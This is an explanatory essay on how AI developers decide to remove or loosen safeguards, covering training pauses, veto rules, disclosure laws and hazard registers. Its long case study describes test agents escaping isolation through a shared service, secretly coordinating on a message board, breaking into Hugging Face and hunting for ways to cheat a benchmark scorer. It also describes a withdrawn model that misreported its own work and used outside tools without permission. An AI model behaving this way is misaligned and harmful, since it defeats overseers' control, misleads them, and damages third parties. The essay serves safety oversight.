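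A company can also keep one model and vary the safeguards by user, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and started a trusted-access programme. Security teams and attackers both look for vulnerabilities in a network, so they need much of the same help. If the classifier blocks less for approved users, the safety case for those users has to rely more on vetting and monitoring. Test results for the public version would then be of little use for judging the risk from approved users, and the developer would need separate evidence for that group.

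### Pauses and how they ended

When a company stops training a model, the stop is a safeguard because it prevents the model from attacking anything during training. Resuming training removes that safeguard, so it needs the same kind of justification as removing any other.

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then built a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release, while it extended its monitoring and attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses.

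The hazard in this case was an agent escaping its environment, and much of the work could resume only after staff had moved it to an upgraded environment. Many workloads were still waiting for this in August, and safety and alignment research had priority. The condition for OpenAI's largest planned training run was less specific. The company wanted to see from smaller runs how the model behaved, whether the safeguards worked, and whether there was more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later account in *Path to Astra*.

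Despite the new environments, on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The hazard was again escape. The work resumed with a stronger safeguard than before, as OpenAI now trains frontier models without any live internet connection.

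The end of the pause attracted less notice than its start. OpenAI gave the pause's length in a post on 18 November, but according to Infocom, a Greek technology site, TechCrunch asked the company around the end of the month whether the pause was still in force. Since the public had heard about this safeguard, OpenAI could have published a dated notice listing the tests the new environment had passed.

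Developers can also hold back a finished model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about the September decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. The company disclosed which tests had gone badly, so readers at least know what a successor has to improve on.

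On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The hazards that concerned him were theft of the model's weights and poor alignment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

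Those figures describe effort, not how hard it would now be to steal the weights, which depends on the issues that remain. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so resuming depends on the company's own judgment. A measurable condition might be that an outside team spends a month trying to reach the weights and fails.

Six weeks is a substantial concession in an industry where, as Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A News reports that OpenAI also complained that its September pause hurt it competitively, and cited this as a reason for common standards. The pressure on both companies is real, and because each extra week of caution sets them back, it affects how far to trust a return condition that only they can judge.

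### Who has to approve

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines address part of this worry by giving several people the power to stop a training run. Before the company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team should write a safety case. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, these are the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.

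Like layers of protection, three vetoes help most if the reviewers would notice different problems. They are less likely to when they rely on the same document and answer to the same company, so the dissent helps by giving them a second document.

The guidelines also try to change the reviewers' incentives. The executives responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case and any incident, and OpenAI is to include this in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

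Some of the rules take effect without a meeting. For example, a run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. IT之家 adds that staff should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. A simple hazard register can miss these dependencies.

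thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list and would add more vetoes, for the board and for ordinary technical staff, to avoid concentrating them at one level of management. He also wants a model's attempt to do something forbidden to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That is a useful amendment for anyone who has to decide whether to keep the safeguard, because blocked attempts are the evidence that it is doing something. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

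The larger gap is that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but, as The Indian Express notes, leave out internal and external deployment. Under these guidelines, the three vetoes would apply to a new training run but not to a decision to loosen the classifier on a public product. For deployment, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. A model that is already public has no next stage, so loosening its safeguards later would need a separate rule.

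Outside assessors are beginning to examine AI developers. OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under the terms thezvi quotes from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

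These terms are decent for a first attempt. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and thezvi points out that the terms fall short of that. OpenAI seems to have weakened its commitment within ten weeks, although the assessments are a pilot and it may still extend them.

### What the law makes developers publish

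California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

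The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Zhu summarises it, companies that sign must assess their framework at least every 12 months and include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework changed. They have five business days to send the update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

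Zhu objects that a company can meet both duties with a general explanation. For example, it could justify a revision as a move to less prescriptive safeguard requirements without saying which requirements it had dropped. The early figures provide no evidence that the Californian duty has made companies more forthcoming. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions from before 2026, and 67% in the five since then. With so few revisions, and different companies in each group, the comparison can't show that the law had no effect.

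Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic's redlines come close to this. Zhu traced the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 of the policy and found that it marked all five material changes, while the two prose summaries Anthropic published with it didn't clearly announce two of them. But the redline didn't make clear whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened the policy. Listing the changes with their directions might take a company a day, because the people who drafted the revision already know what they changed. Zhu would limit the list to material changes to keep companies from burying important changes under hundreds of trivial ones.

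Companies may also keep more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal compliance, covers externally deployed models, and internal models in some cases where they might get around oversight. If OpenAI loosened only the Preparedness Framework, it might be able to argue that the legal duty didn't apply. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has removed the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check the descriptions.

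All these duties concern documents, whereas American reactor owners have to account to their regulator for changes to the plant itself. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, so a company that promised a particular classifier and switched it off without saying so would be taking a legal risk. But a company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could switch off the same classifier and argue that its remaining safeguards were appropriate. A developer with a vaguer framework therefore has less to disclose when it removes a safeguard.

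Illinois is due to add audits from 2028, which could reveal gaps between a company's framework and what it does. Auditors would also need earlier versions of the framework, because an auditor who works only from the current text will assume that a standard weakened without notice is the original one.

### Limits that loosen as confidence grows

The newest proposals would set conditions in advance for loosening safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could move as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards.

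This is better than a limit with no exit condition, which a company will eventually drop under pressure. It depends on having something to measure. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability *p* at each of *N* steps, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

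A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. If a model's perplexity fell below a set limit, its developer would have to prove that the next set of safeguards works. At the first limit, OpenAI wants this proof to cover monitoring, which it has found gets harder as models become more capable.

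In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei called for the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to what Anthropic itself promised before version 3.0, and it is consistent with the reason the company gave for dropping that promise. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. It also reports that critics responded to his earlier proposals by saying tighter regulation could restrict competition and let established companies shape the rules.

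OpenAI's proposal is vaguer about enforcement. Infocom notes that it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous by letting it reason for longer, without changing its perplexity. The other evaluations that OpenAI proposes using alongside perplexity would have to detect this increase in danger.

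## What follows when the list of hazards is incomplete?

A company can check a safeguard only against the hazards in its register. If a hazard is missing or badly recorded, the company can follow every rule for removing safeguards and still remove one it needs.

### Four gaps

The simplest gap is a hazard that nobody listed, which can make the safeguard against it look redundant. Take the filter that blocks long strings of encoded text, whose purpose nobody had written down. Suppose the red team finds that switching it off changes neither H1 (serious help with a weapon) nor H2 (an agent acting outside its authorised scope). Its risk achievement worth (RAW) is then 1.0, and the company would reasonably retire it. Suppose also that AI agents try to pass each other hidden messages 10 times a year, the filter misses one attempt in 10, and nothing else stops them. Successful messages would then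 be the most frequent event, at 1 a year, and would raise the true total from 0.27 events a year to 1.27. Without the filter the total would be 10.27, so the filter's true RAW is 10.27/1.27, or about 8.

A company can also list a hazard but underestimate it. If agents try to leave their scope 2,000 times a year instead of the recorded 20, H2 comes to 12 events a year instead of 0.12. The register still links the right safeguards to the hazard, but their ranking is wrong. Network isolation's RAW should be about 49 instead of 22.8, and the output classifier's 1.2 instead of 11.6. An engineer who wanted to turn isolation off for a day would calculate that this adds 0.016 events, when it would add 1.6.

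Analysts who fill in one row at a time can miss a path from one hazard to another. Suppose an agent that leaves its scope can also switch off the output classifier, and staff take a month to notice. Without isolation, the company should expect 6 such events a year, so the classifier would be off for about half the year. H1 would then occur about 1.6 times a year, ten times the figure in the register. Isolation already ranks first, so its position doesn't change. But the register links it only to H2, so the risk owner for H1 would never see a proposal to remove it.

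The last gap concerns the system boundary, which separates what a safety case covers from what it leaves out. Suppose the company measured isolation's 2% miss rate by having agents try to connect directly to the internet, and left the server that supplies their software outside the safety case. If agents can get out through that server, the 2% doesn't account for that route. The server's access rules are then an important safeguard, but they are missing from the register and the ranking, and the team that runs the server can loosen them without asking anyone.

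### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

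The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to know the most that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. It also left out the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions. Removing these safeguards is reasonable if their purpose is to stop customers from misusing the model, since a test has no customers.

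That left isolation as the main safeguard. OpenAI names the risks that its network controls addressed: unauthorised outbound connections, access to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI also intended to keep the agents fully isolated from one another.

Neither held. From 8 July, agents left messages for each other on a shared internal service that supplied them with software, and they reached the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran commands on live servers and copied private data between 11 and 13 July.

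The agents were trying to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were looking for a general way to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. The agents suspected the scorer might check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators know, it did not.

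Neither report includes a hazard register for the test, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure what was on the list. OpenAI names escape to the internet among the risks, so it seems to have underrated that hazard rather than omitted it. Cooperation between agents is more likely to have been missing. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but Wijk and colleagues understand that nobody had designed the shared service to do so. The boundary was also wrong, since OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access isn't enough when agents can reach shared services that lead outside. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into paths that people miss when they assess each weakness separately.

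Some staff had noticed early signs of this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. The responders rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. By July the hazard was known, but no procedure required anyone to recheck the claims that depended on the agents being isolated.

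Security specialists and AI safety researchers have interpreted the incident differently. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented it, although more capable agents will need better ones. One of the three investigators titled a personal post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions make sense, because programs that break out of a network are an old problem, but it was harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate and that some would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

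Later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight and based partly on preliminary experiments. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the safeguards, but thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

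If that is right, safeguards against customers' misuse were also protecting against the models' own misbehaviour. Anyone who asked only whether a test needed protection from customers would have missed this. OpenAI could have run monitors that alerted staff but blocked nothing, which would have kept part of the protection without distorting the measurement.

### How many hazards are missing?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, capture-recapture, also works on lists of hazards. Suppose two teams analyse the same system separately. One lists 30 hazards, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap, the estimated total is

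$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

The first team found 30 hazards, including 18 of the second team's 24, or three-quarters. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 40. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four would be missing. With counts this small, chance alone could put the number missing anywhere from none to about nine.

The estimate assumes that being on one team's list doesn't make a hazard more likely to be on the other's. In practice, some hazards are much easier to spot than others. Suppose there are really 60 hazards, 24 obvious and 36 obscure. Each team finds 20 of the obvious ones, and the first team also finds 10 obscure ones while the second finds four. The lists again have 30 and 24 entries, and the expected overlap is 17.8. The teams would probably see much the same results as before, but about 24 hazards would be missing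 from both lists instead of four.

Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, for the same reason that common-cause failures make several safeguards look stronger together than they are. If two teams both assumed that agents work alone, both would omit cooperation between agents, and the formula would not reveal the omission. Teams that asked the same language model for ideas would have a similar problem. The company can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds and methods, for instance by having one use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the other a fault tree.

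The teams also have to agree on which entries match. If they decide that only 15 of the 18 shared hazards match, the estimate rises to 48, with nine missing. The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the missing hazards could be trivial or worse than everything on the list. The comparison is most useful when two careful teams overlap on only a few entries, because the company then has good reason to stop removing safeguards until it has searched further for hazards.

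### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers face the same problem with automated driving, because a car can cause a crash when every part works as designed. A camera might mistake the side of a white lorry for bright sky, for example. The international standard for such cases, ISO 21448 (2022), sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
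|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Leave alone | Redesign the car or restrict where it can drive |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | Search for them, then show that few enough remain |

Engineers look for unknown dangerous scenarios by driving in varied conditions and running simulations. When they find one, they can fix the problem. They have to claim only that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that they have found every dangerous scenario.

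A simple calculation gives a rough limit on that risk. If a surprise happens with probability *r* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is about *e*^(−*rn*), which is 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* runs without a surprise, engineers can be 95% confident that

$$r < \frac{3}{n}$$

An AI company that watches 30,000 agent runs and sees nothing unexpected can conclude that surprises happen in fewer than one run in 10,000. It doesn't need to predict what the surprises would be, but someone has to be able to recognise one.

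The July incident shows how easily the assumptions fail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that shared a service, and after some of them started a message board, hundreds of others joined it. Such runs aren't independent, so 30,000 of them could provide far less evidence than the formula implies. The runs also have to resemble future use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that designers of autonomous systems may not know the operating environment fully, or at all, which makes unknown and unsafe scenarios more likely. A new AI model can also make old runs irrelevant, even if the environment stays the same.

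### Writing down the doubts

Another engineering answer is to record doubts as carefully as evidence. A doubt that could overturn a claim in a safety case is called a "defeater". It may be a reason to think that the claim is false, or that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support it. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes as a more rigorous and critical approach to safety cases, developed by some of the people who first proposed structured safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the approach to a coding agent in a worked example, where the structure of the argument changes as people assess the defeaters.

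For OpenAI's tests, the entries at the end of June might have looked like this:

| Claim | Doubt | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet. | They can use shared services that connect to it. | A red-team test that includes every service within the agents' reach |
| Agents can't communicate. | Staff have seen them leave messages. | An explanation of how, and a repeat test after the repair |
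| A score measures one agent's ability. | Agents may be sharing answers. | A comparison with agents that run alone |
| The hazard list is nearly complete. | Two teams' lists barely overlap. | A third search by a different method |

The table is useful because of a rule that nobody may rely on a claim while a serious doubt about it remains open, unless the risk owner accepts the doubt in writing. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether one alert justified stopping a test. With a table like this, they could have checked whether the claims the test's safety depended on were still true, and they would have found the answer in the second row.

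People can record only the doubts that occur to them, so defeaters work best against hazards that somebody already suspects. Staff may also rush through a long list of doubts, as they do with a long queue of alarms. The company can reduce this risk by concentrating on claims that support removing a safeguard. If the claim is "the classifier already stops everything that this filter stops", the doubt to settle is whether the filter stops anything that the classifier misses.

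### Does an advanced AI system have a boundary?

All these methods assume that engineers can define the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) questions whether they can do this for advanced AI. Long first describes how assurance normally works. Designers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for, which are usually the parts they control. If the boundary is too small, the argument omits some risks, and if it is too large, designers have to answer for risks they can't affect. They then assure the system for a particular environment, its "operational design domain", such as motorways in dry weather. They usually consider only intended use and leave out deliberate attacks.

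Long argues that anyone who tries this on a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. It is therefore unclear how to apply the methods to such a system, or whether they work.

The July incident illustrates why each assumption is fragile. The agents used computers that belonged to other companies, so it is hard to say where the system ended. They left the environment OpenAI had prepared for them by their own decision, whereas a car can't decide to leave dry weather. The adversarial behaviour came from the models themselves rather than from an outsider attacking or misusing the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that traditional safety cases need clear boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, and that modern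 AI has none of these. However, it proposes new templates rather than waiting for better theory.

The best reply to Long is that a developer can choose a boundary and an operating domain instead of discovering them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* gives a worked example in which an invented company, RobotCorp, assures its own configured coding agent. RobotCorp lists the underlying Gemini model and the internet among the things the case relies on but doesn't assure. RobotCorp also has to record how the system can change while the safety claim lasts.

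Operating domains can work the same way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending them from automated driving to AI in general, with categories for where a system operates and who uses it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests testing AI agents in military command on scenarios sampled from a declared operating space. Testers could then state how much of that space they had covered without claiming to have listed everything that could happen.

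The safety case would then make two claims, that the system is safe inside its domain and that the safeguards keep it there. Red teams can already test the second claim without a theory of agency. Developers don't always state the first claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's case defines neither a target system nor its boundary, so it is unclear what the case is about. Google DeepMind could add both definitions without new science.

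This reply is sound only while the safeguards can contain the model. In July they couldn't, and the agents ended up outside the declared domain. If a model could get past any barrier its developers can build, declaring a domain would do little to show that the system was safe, and the safety case would have to rest on the model's goals. Long's objection would then apply in full. It is a serious obstacle to safety cases for much more capable systems, but a poor reason to omit the boundary from the safety case for a system in use now.

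### Safeguards without a named hazard

Some safeguards are useful whatever goes wrong. Isolation limits what a model can reach, a shutdown limits how long an incident lasts, and a staged release limits how many people it affects at first. A company could keep these safeguards without tying each to a particular hazard, but it should give them no credit against unlisted hazards, since nobody can measure a miss rate for an unknown event.

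The incident supports this policy. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until it understood the alert, it would probably have prevented the break-in, even if nobody had yet recognised cooperation between agents as a hazard. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that doesn't depend on diagnosing the cause of an alert. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive.

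General safeguards can be weak, though. Isolation failed, and the shutdown took days. OpenAI stopped the active tests on 20 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, and then found another version running on 29 July.

A subtler weakness of staged release is that the first stage may be too small to reveal an unlisted hazard. Suppose the hazard harms one user in 50,000 each month, and a company with a million users starts with 10,000 of them. It should expect 0.2 cases in the first month, instead of the 20 expected from a full release. But it has an 82% chance of seeing no cases, and may wrongly conclude that it is safe to expand. An intermediate stage with 100,000 users would have an 86% chance of producing at least one case within a month, so it is worth including.

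One objection is that, by this reasoning, the company could never remove a safeguard, since any filter might be the only barrier against a hazard that nobody has imagined. The company would keep paying for safeguards that do nothing. The same reasoning could also support removing a safeguard, since the unlisted hazard may be one that the safeguard itself causes.

A company can address this by keeping the list of general safeguards short and setting a review date for every safeguard. The encoded-text filter wouldn't qualify as general, because it acts on only one kind of output. Staff could keep it for, say, 90 days while they look for its purpose, then remove it on a trial basis if they find none. Isolation would qualify, but its owner would still have to retest it by a set date and after every change of model, because it can become less effective without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's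 *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) points out that after a change of model, a monitor's rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them.

Trial removal is weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose the company switches the filter off for 5% of traffic for a month. If agents try to pass hidden messages 10 times a year, the unfiltered traffic will contain 0.04 attempts on average, so the company will almost certainly see none. The filter's own log is better evidence, because it should show about nine blocked attempts a year, and staff can read it without the risk of switching the filter off.

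If nothing suspicious turns up, the company can let the filter record matches without blocking them, first for a small share of traffic and then for all of it, and switch it off when the time limit expires. This might still expose the company to a rare hazard, but the risk may be reasonable for a filter of this kind. If the company turned off isolation in a live trial, the first sign of an unexpected hazard could be a break-in at another company. When the time limit on isolation expires, the company should test turning it off in a closed environment and keep it on everywhere else.
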